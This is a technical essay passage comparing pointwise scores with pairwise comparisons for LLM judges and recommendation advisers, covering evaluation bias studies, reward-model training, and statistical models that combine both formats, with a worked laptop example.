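Comparing two options makes small differences easier to see, including differences that shouldn't matter. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that LLM judges favour long answers and an authoritative tone, and that these biases are stronger when the judge compares two answers than when it scores each one alone. This is the same effect that Hsee described, but the result is worse here because the number of words in an answer, unlike the number of entries in a dictionary, often isn't worth noticing.

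*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) also found that scores were more stable than pairwise comparisons. Adding features that LLM judges like but that don't make an answer better reversed about 35% of the judges' pairwise preferences, but only about 9% of the preferences implied by their scores. Some of that stability may come from the coarse scale, because a bias that reverses a close comparison may be too small to turn a 3 into a 4. In that case, the scores would also miss small improvements in quality.

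The bias matters most when the people who write the options know how the adviser will judge them. A landlord who knows that an adviser compares listings side by side could add confident, detailed text to win close comparisons. That text would help the landlord less if the adviser scored each listing separately, which also prevents the adviser from favouring a listing because it comes first or second.

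Jeong and colleagues propose a remedy in which the judge analyses each answer on its own before comparing the two. This improved comparisons on LLMBar, a test whose worse answers are designed to look good. It also did better than scoring on the standard MT-Bench questions. The weakness of comparisons therefore seems to come partly from judging a pair before examining either answer properly.

### Accuracy and cost

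The clearest evidence for comparisons comes from a task whose outcomes don't depend on another judge's opinion. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, asked six LLMs how hard the questions in two medical licensing exams were, then checked their estimates against real candidates' results. Each LLM rated each question once from 0 to 100 and compared it with about 40 others, in both orders. The researchers turned the comparisons into Bradley–Terry scores.

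The comparisons had a higher rank correlation with real difficulty than the 0–100 ratings did in 11 of the 12 combinations of LLM and exam. For Gemma 4 31B, the best of the six LLMs, the correlation was 0.424 with comparisons and 0.349 with ratings on one exam, and 0.439 and 0.411 on the other. Rating a question requires some idea of how well the candidates do overall, which the prompt didn't provide, while comparing two questions only requires an idea of which is harder.

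But the comparisons used far more calls than the ratings. Comparing each question with 40 others in both orders takes about 40 calls per question, because each call covers two questions, while a rating takes one. About 10 to 15 comparisons per question were enough to reach roughly 95% of the correlation achieved with the full set. With only five, comparisons still beat ratings in all six cases on one exam, but in only three of six on the other. The comparison format therefore seems to help, but part of its advantage comes from averaging more judgments.

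A stronger model that only gives scores can also do about as well as smaller models that make comparisons too. On the held-out questions, a single rating per question from Claude Opus 5 had correlations of 0.443 and 0.488 with real difficulty. The best combinations of signals from the smaller LLMs, which included comparisons, reached 0.447 and 0.494. An advantage of the smaller models is that an exam board can run them on its own computers without sending secret questions to another company.

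In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) found no clear advantage for comparisons on a different task. They used debates from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their minds. An LLM judged the replies on features such as concrete examples and a confrontational tone, either by scoring each exchange or by comparing it with 16 others. A statistical model then used these judgments to predict which of two replies had changed the poster's mind.

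| Features | Accuracy with scores | Accuracy with comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 62.6% | 61.4% |
| The 16 most reliable | 62.1% | 61.5% |

Each figure is uncertain by more than three percentage points either way, so the differences could easily be due to chance. The comparisons took 32,000 calls, almost seven times the 4,800 used for scoring. The researchers scored the options in two rounds of 2,400 calls each and averaged the results.

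Comparisons were more useful for deciding which features to judge. Arnaudo and colleagues made up 200 job application letters that differed in 16 known ways, such as years of experience. They found all 16 by having an LLM describe the differences between pairs of letters, and 13 by having an LLM read all the letters at once and list their features. Once the features were known, scoring each letter several times and averaging the results tracked them about as well as comparisons did. This fits Hsee's explanation, because seeing a second letter shows a judge which features vary, and the judge can then look for those features in each letter alone.

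*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) had LLMs judge replies to hateful posts and found no significant difference between scores and comparisons. Many of the models gave every reply the same score, which made their scores useless for choosing. But when the scores varied, they could be better than comparisons. When Qwen 2.5 72B judged coherence, its scores agreed with people's judgments at 0.353, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.245 for its comparisons.

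By contrast, *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) cites an essay-marking study by Shibata and Miyamura in which comparisons matched the correct marks far better than scores did. With the small Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, agreement was 0.633 for comparisons and 0.021 for simple scores. Agreement that close to zero suggests the judge could hardly use the scale.

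### Which format suits which task

| Task | Format with better support | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether one option meets a standard | Scores | The meaning of the scale may drift |
| Choosing between two similar options | Comparisons | Length, tone or position may decide |
| Choosing the best of four | Neither | Results depend on the judge and the budget |
| Ranking a long list with a weak judge | Comparisons | About ten calls per option |
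| Ranking a long list with a strong judge | Scores | Close options may tie |
| Judging text that its writers can tailor to the judge | Scores | A coarse scale may miss real differences |

Some tasks present only one option at a time, so the judge has to score it without a comparison. The judge in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) approves or blocks each step of a longer task as it happens. Adding comparisons to its training still raised a standard measure of accuracy by 2.5 points.

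Tied scores explain part of the disagreement between studies. Comparisons helped GPT-5 most when it had given the same score to options it could tell apart, and they help less when a judge already uses the whole scale. An adviser's developers can easily check for ties by scoring a sample of realistic shortlists. The sample should include options that are hard to tell apart, because a few obviously bad ones make any judge look accurate.

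Finding out which format is more accurate takes more data, because only pairs on which the formats disagree can show a difference. Suppose developers collect 100 pairs in which the scores favour one option and the comparison favours the other, and ask users which option they prefer after trying both. If users side with the comparison 60 times or more, chance is an unlikely explanation. But if conflicts are as rare as the clear reversals that Ford and colleagues found, the developers would need between 800 and 4,800 pairs to find those 100. The choice of format also matters less when conflicts are rare. If the formats favour different options in 5% of pairs, switching formats can change at most 5% of recommendations between two options.

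## How can scores and comparisons be combined?

An adviser can use scores to judge whether an option is good enough, and comparisons to separate options with tied scores. The simplest way to combine them is to give each option one value, chosen so that the values stay close to the scores and the differences between values stay close to the comparisons.

### A joint estimate

Write *u*ᵢ for the final value of option *i*. Let *t*ᵢ be its per-option score, converted into log-odds and shifted so that the scores on the list average zero, and let *Y*ᵢⱼ be the log-odds of preferring *i* to *j*. The adviser chooses the values that minimise

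λ · Σ(*u*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ)² + Σ(*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ − *Y*ᵢⱼ)²

The first sum runs over the options and the second over the pairs. The number λ sets how much weight the scores get relative to the comparisons. If λ is close to zero, the comparisons determine *u* almost entirely, and if it is very large, *u* reproduces the scores.

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each *u*ᵢ is zero:

λ(*u*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ) + sum over the other options *j* of (*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ − *Y*ᵢⱼ) = 0

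Adding these equations over all the options cancels every comparison, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The values *u* must therefore have the same average as *t*, which is zero. With three options and all three pairs compared, the differences *u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ then add up to 3*u*ᵢ. The log-odds add up to 3*s*ᵢ, where *s* is the list of scores that the Hodge decomposition fits to the comparisons alone. The solution is

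*u* = (λ*t* + 3*s*)/(λ + 3)

This is a weighted average of the two lists. For *n* options, *n* replaces 3. The same λ therefore gives the scores less weight on a longer list, where each option takes part in more comparisons. With λ at 1.5, the scores get 33% of the weight when there are three options and 13% when there are ten.

If some pairs are missing, the formula no longer holds, but the minimum still exists. An option that nobody has compared keeps its score *t*. The scores also link groups of options that have no comparisons between them, which comparisons alone can't do.

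### Ratings for the three laptops

Suppose laptops A, B and C have average ratings of 7, 7 and 8 out of 10. If one point is worth 0.6 log-odds, an option rated one point higher should win about 65% of comparisons, and the rescaled scores *t* are −0.2, −0.2 and 0.4. The scores *s* from the comparisons are 0.147, 0 and −0.147.

| λ | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.147 | 0 | −0.147 | A, B, C |
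| 1 | 0.060 | −0.050 | −0.010 | A, C, B |
| 3 | −0.026 | −0.100 | 0.126 | C, A, B |
| Very large | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | C, then A and B almost tied |

A and C tie when 0.6λ = 3 × 0.295, so at a λ of about 1.47. The adviser should recommend A below that value and C above it. A single rating point can decide between them because the comparisons mostly cancel out around the cycle, leaving A only 0.295 ahead of C.

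The cyclic part stays at 0.70 on each pair for every λ, because no list of values can account for it. The ratings therefore help decide whether to overrule the majority of six who prefer C to A or the majority of seven who prefer B to C, but they don't resolve the cycle.

### Estimating the scale and λ

Developers have to estimate the value of a rating point from a larger set of options than the shortlist. They can collect many pairs with both ratings and comparisons, then regress the log-odds of winning on the difference in rating. The three laptops alone would give a slope of −0.22 per point, because C loses to B more heavily than it beats A. Noise in the ratings also flattens the slope. If half the variance in the rating differences is noise, the fitted value of a point is half the true value, so developers need repeated ratings to correct for the noise.

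Repeated answers also help to estimate λ. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the most probable values *u* are those that minimise the formula with

λ = (error variance of the log-odds) / (error variance of the rescaled scores)

Suppose the laptop results come from an LLM judge that answered every question ten times. The log-odds of a share *p* from *n* answers have a variance of about 1/(*np*(1−*p*)), which averages 0.46 over the three pairs. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average of ten has a variance of 0.225 squared points, or 0.081 after conversion into log-odds. These two variances give a λ of 5.6, so the adviser would recommend C.

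However, repetition only reveals errors that change from one answer to the next. If the judge's scores also have a lasting error for each laptop, with a standard deviation of one point, the variance of the rescaled scores rises to 0.44 and λ falls to about 1.0, which puts A first. The comparisons may have lasting errors too, and the cycle is evidence of them if the laptops have one true order. The cycle's sum of squares suggests that the comparisons have a variance of about 1.5 instead of 0.46, which would raise λ above 3 and put C first again. An estimate from a single cycle is very rough, but these calculations show that λ is hard to determine from the judge's answers alone.

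It is better to choose the λ and the scale that best predict which options users prefer after trying them. Testing the predictions on further comparisons by the same judge would be easier, but it would favour comparisons over scores because the new comparisons would share the errors of the earlier ones.

Combining the two formats cannot remove errors that both share. Suppose the judge overrates laptops with polished descriptions by the same amounts in both formats. If *q* denotes the true values and *b* these errors, then *t* and *s* both equal *q* + *b*, and so does every weighted average of them, whatever the value of λ. The agreement between the formats then looks like confirmation. Partly shared errors also limit the benefit. Averaging two equally accurate formats halves the error variance if their errors are independent, but reduces it by only 10% if the errors have a correlation of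 0.8. An adviser gains more from a second format if it comes from a different judge or a judge with different information.

### Models for rankings with scores

The joint estimate treats ratings as if they could take any value and log-odds as if they were direct measurements. A statistical model can instead give the probability of each answer in its original form. *A Unified Statistical Learning Model for Rankings and Scores* (Pearce and Erosheva, 2022) does this for judges who both score and rank a set of options.

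Their Mallows–Binomial model gives each option a true quality *p* between 0 and 1. A score from 0 to *M* follows the binomial distribution, as if the judge tossed *M* coins that each land heads with probability *p* and reported the number of heads. The rankings follow the Mallows model, in which the probability of a ranking is proportional to

e^(−θ*d*)

where *d* is the number of pairs on which the ranking disagrees with the consensus. The order of the qualities *p* determines the consensus, so one set of numbers has to account for both kinds of answer. The data also determine θ, which is large when the judges' rankings are alike, so the researchers don't have to set the relative trust by hand.

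Without scores, the most probable consensus is the Kemeny ranking, which for the laptops is A, B, C. The result changes if each of the ten buyers also rates every laptop out of 10, with the same averages as before. The order A, B, C contradicts 12 of the 30 pairwise judgments in their rankings, and C, A, B contradicts 14. But A, B, C requires A's quality to be at least as high as C's, so its closest fit to the ratings is an expected 7.33 for every laptop. C, A, B fits all three averages exactly. The rankings and ratings together are nearly four times as probable under C, A, B, so the model recommends C.

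The ratings prevail partly because of the binomial assumption, which implies that individual ratings of an option that averages 7 have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If real ratings vary more than that, the model gives them too much weight. Pearce and Erosheva mention the beta-binomial distribution as an alternative that allows for extra variation. They also note that a Bradley–Terry model could replace the Mallows model. This change would suit an adviser that has separate comparisons instead of rankings.

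They applied their model to a grant panel in which nine judges discussed 18 proposals. The judges scored each proposal openly between 1.0 and 5.0, in steps of a tenth, and after all the discussions they privately listed their top six. A top-six list puts at most 87 pairs of proposals in order. Seven judges gave a list, and they contradicted their own scores on 2, 4, 4, 5, 7, 11 and 22 pairs. Some judges may have changed their minds by the end, or been franker in private.

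The combined model benefited from both scores and rankings. The scores separated five proposals that no judge had ranked in the top six, which rankings alone couldn't do. One of these five had the same estimated quality, 0.563, as a proposal that at least one judge had ranked. The model put the ranked proposal first, although its average score was slightly worse. It also gave a range of plausible positions for each proposal. If the agency could fund only six, Pearce and Erosheva would fund four and choose the last two from three close contenders, perhaps by lottery.

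Nobody knows the true quality of these proposals, so the example shows that the results are sensible but can't show that they are accurate. The model also assumes that the judges share the same criteria and that, given the true qualities, their scores and rankings are independent. Both assumptions are doubtful. The laptop buyers have three different sets of tastes, which the model would treat as noise around one consensus. A judge who misunderstands a proposal will probably both score and rank it wrongly, which is the problem of shared errors again.

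*Integrating Rankings into Quantized Scores in Peer Review* (2022) presents a method that computes new scores directly from each reviewer's scores and rankings, without assuming that papers have a true quality, that one overall ranking exists, or that the two kinds of answer are independent. Quantized scores are limited to a few values, which leaves many papers tied. The method keeps these scores because each reviewer sees only a few papers, so the rankings contain little information about the whole list. It suits an editor who wants finer scores but will still make the decision, while an adviser that has to name one option needs a further rule for choosing it.

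### Training a reward model on both

Developers can also combine the two formats when they train a reward model. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) tested both formats on the same questions and answers. Three to five annotators first rated both answers to a question on five-point scales, then chose the better answer and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better.

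Ratings and comparisons mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in two answers' helpfulness ratings and the strength of the annotators' preference between them. But the comparisons added information that the ratings lacked, since annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

The researchers trained the language model Llama 3.1 70B on each format alone and on both in turn. They tested the resulting models on the 2,985 tasks in RewardBench.

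| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Comparisons, ignoring strength | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7% |
| Ratings of helpfulness | 93.0% |
| Ratings, then the same ratings converted into comparisons | 92.9% |
| Ratings, then real comparisons | 93.7% |
| Comparisons, then ratings | 92.2% |

In the fourth row, a second round of training without new judgments didn't help, so the gain to 93.7% seems to come from the annotators' comparisons. The last row shows that the scale matters in training too. After training on comparisons, the model's scores ranged from about −35 to 5, and it then had to learn ratings from 0 to 4. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the large errors at the start of the second stage undid the benefit.

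But the gain over ratings alone is small. If every task counted equally, 0.7 points would be about 21 tasks, and the sampling error of a 93% score would be about half a point. The table gives one score per method, with no error margins or repeated runs. For each learning rate, the researchers also tested up to four saved versions of the model on RewardBench and reported the best score, which can make a lucky result look like an improvement. When they removed 42 questions that overlapped with the test, the combined model scored 93.3%, 0.3 points above the original ratings-only result.

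Later work gives indirect support. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one network with two outputs, one for comparisons and one for ratings on several criteria. With Gemma 2B and the smaller of two training sets, the comparison output scored 71.0% on RewardBench, against 64.2% for a model trained on comparisons alone. With Mistral 7B, the ratings output scored 64.4% on the newer RM-Bench, against 52.0% for a model trained on ratings alone. These gains are much larger, but part of the improvement may come from the combined models having more training data than either baseline.

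Other studies on related data leave the question open. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compared ratings and comparisons on the HelpSteer2 data across many base models and found that ratings did much better. It didn't combine them, and the comparison data left out pairs that annotators couldn't tell apart. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a successor to the original data set, kept the loss weighted by preference strength but started its comparison training from an ordinary language model rather than one already trained on ratings. Neither study repeats the 2024 test of adding comparisons to ratings on matched data with several training runs.

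### What only the ratings can supply

In the joint estimate, the comparisons cancel out when the values are averaged, so the scores alone determine the overall level of the values. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how much this level matters when a reward model selects answers across different questions.

The researchers trained small models on human ratings of four answers to each of 5,239 questions. One version learned the average rating of the four answers and the differences between the answers. A second learned only the differences, and a third learned the differences together with an average taken from another question. They trained each version five times with matched starting points, and had the models select the best 30% of all the answers to 1,123 new questions.

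For the larger of two model sizes, the version with the correct averages selected answers that people rated 0.118 points higher on a 0-to-4 scale than those selected by the version without averages (95% interval 0.072 to 0.160). The difference was positive in all five pairs of runs. But the version without averages ranked answers to the same question slightly more accurately (76.1% compared with 75.3%).

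A renter comparing three flats needs to know how good they are overall only if she might keep looking instead of taking the best of the three.

### Scores first, then comparisons

An adviser can use scores and comparisons at different stages rather than merge them. It can score every option, drop those that score too low, and compare only the finalists. For 100 flats and five finalists, this takes 100 scores and 20 comparisons, with each pair compared in both orders. Comparing every pair of flats in both orders would take 9,900 comparisons.

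The main risk is that the adviser eliminates the best option because of its score, before making any comparisons. The adviser can reduce this risk by letting the number of finalists depend on the accuracy of the scores. If each flat's average rating has a standard error of half a point, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 0.7 points, so the adviser should keep every flat within two standard errors, or about 1.4 points, of the top. If the number of finalists were fixed, it might have to choose arbitrarily among a dozen flats that all score 8.

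When scores and comparisons conflict over two finalists, the adviser follows the comparison by design. If the comparisons among finalists form a cycle, the adviser needs another rule. It could break the cycle by returning to the scores, which would select C among the laptops. The joint estimate selects A from the same data when it gives the scores little weight, so the order in which an adviser uses scores and comparisons can matter as much as the answers.

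Eliminating an option can also change which of the remaining options is recommended, as when laptop B sold out and C replaced A. That is reasonable if B was eliminated because the buyer couldn't afford it, but less so if B scored a tenth of a point below the cutoff. In that case, the adviser should check whether a slightly lower cutoff would change the recommendation.

### Comparisons on each criterion, then the user's weights

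An adviser can also compare options on one criterion at a time, turn those comparisons into scores, and let the user decide how much each criterion matters. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, built such a system, which also finds the criteria itself. For many pairs of options, an LLM lists reasons for choosing either one, then condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 criteria, such as emotional depth for films. It then compares options on each criterion, with "negligible difference" counting as a tie. A separate Bradley–Terry fit for each criterion turns these comparisons into a score for every option. The researchers also tried asking the LLM to give each option a value directly, but the comparisons consistently produced better ratings.

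The system learns the user's weights from choices between pairs of options. After each choice, it displays what it has inferred, for example that the user likes emotional films, and the user can confirm, remove or change the statement. The final weights *w* minimise

(misfit to the user's choices) + (penalty on large weights) + (μ/2) · Σ(*w*ₖ − *m*ₖ)²

where *m*ₖ is the weight on criterion *k* that the user's statements imply and μ sets the trust in those statements. This is close in form to the joint estimate, except that it combines choices with statements about criteria instead of scores for options.

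The researchers tested the system in two preregistered experiments, with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Restricting the model to the discovered criteria improved its predictions of new choices, and users' corrections improved them further. Participants also preferred the profiles the system inferred. But the criteria covered only 14% to 17% of the variation in the numerical representations of dilemmas, films and wines, and 6% for LLM answers. Much of the rest is probably irrelevant to anyone's preferences, but some may matter to a particular user.

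For the laptops, suppose the adviser gives 2 points for first place on a criterion, 1 for second and 0 for third.

| Laptop | Weight | Battery life | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Someone who gives weight 50% of the importance, battery life 30% and price 20% gets totals of 1.2 for A, 1.1 for B and 0.7 for C. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A on two of the three criteria, but weighted totals can't form a cycle. Real scores from separate Bradley–Terry fits would also need a common unit before anyone could weight them, because the size of a gap depends on how consistently the judge answers. Users can weigh half an hour of battery life more easily than half a unit of log-odds.

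A cycle within one criterion doesn't show up in the scores, but it is easier to investigate because the judge has only one question to answer. If the totals favor A but the user prefers B when comparing the two directly, the weights may be wrong, or the user may care about something that isn't on the list, such as the keyboard. The adviser should ask which before changing the weights.

### Judges of unequal reliability

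So far, one judge or panel has supplied each kind of answer. An adviser can also combine several LLM judges, and it then has to decide how much to trust each one. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, show that fitting one Bradley–Terry model to all the judges' preference probabilities is the same as averaging the probabilities first, which treats every judge as equally reliable. Their BT-σ model gives each judge *k* a number *d*ₖ:

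P(judge *k* prefers *i* to *j*) = σ((*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)/*d*ₖ)

A small *d*ₖ means the judge reacts strongly to differences in quality. If two summaries are one unit apart, a judge with a *d*ₖ of 0.5 prefers the better one 88% of the time, and a judge with a *d*ₖ of 2 prefers it 62% of the time. The model estimates the scores and the judges' reliability together, without human labels. On standard tests of machine-written text, it consistently did better than averaging. Judges whose comparisons formed fewer cycles tended to get a smaller *d*ₖ.

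A consistent judge can still be wrong, though. A judge that always prefers the longer summary never produces a cycle. If most of the judges share that preference, the model will learn to equate length with quality and treat the one judge that ignores length as unreliable. Developers still need some human judgments to detect this.

Fitting the model can also give people low reliability weights because their tastes differ. If the ten laptop buyers were the judges, the likelihood would be highest with the four who rank the laptops A, B, C treated as reliable and the other six treated as answering at random. The adviser would then recommend A with great confidence, and the cycle would disappear only because most of the buyers' answers no longer counted. Reliability weights therefore suit questions with a correct answer, such as which summary contains fewer errors. When people want different things,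 equal weights are easier to defend.

### When to report a conflict

Scores and comparisons almost never agree exactly, so before reporting a conflict to the user, the adviser should check whether it is larger than chance would explain. C's rating is one point above B's, which predicts log-odds of 0.6 in C's favour, but the comparisons give 0.85 in B's favour. With ten answers to every question and the rating noise assumed earlier, the difference of 1.45 has a standard error of about 0.8. The difference is less than two standard errors, so the adviser should ask the judge more questions before calling it a conflict. With 100 answers to each question in the same proportions, the difference would be more than five standard errors.

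A clear conflict matters to the user if it could change the recommendation. The adviser can check this by repeating the calculation over the plausible range of λ. For the laptops, the estimates ran from about 1 to more than 5, and A came first at one end of that range and C at the other, so the adviser should present both. It could explain that C has the highest rating and that six in ten people prefer it to A, but that seven in ten prefer B to C and seven in ten prefer A to B. If the ratings had been 8, 7 and 7, A would come first for every λ, and the adviser could recommend it while mentioning that most people preferred C to A in a direct comparison.

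To decide whether a warning is needed, the adviser should look at the cyclic part as well as the gap between the final values. With λ at 3, C leads A by 0.15, which corresponds to a 54% preference and makes the two laptops look about equally acceptable. But whichever laptop the office buys, at least six of the ten people would prefer the same other laptop. The adviser should disclose any clear defeat of the option it recommends.

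An option can win every comparison and still score below the user's minimum. The adviser shouldn't average these results, because they are compatible when the option is the best on a poor list. It should suggest that the user keep looking, or take the option knowing that it falls short.
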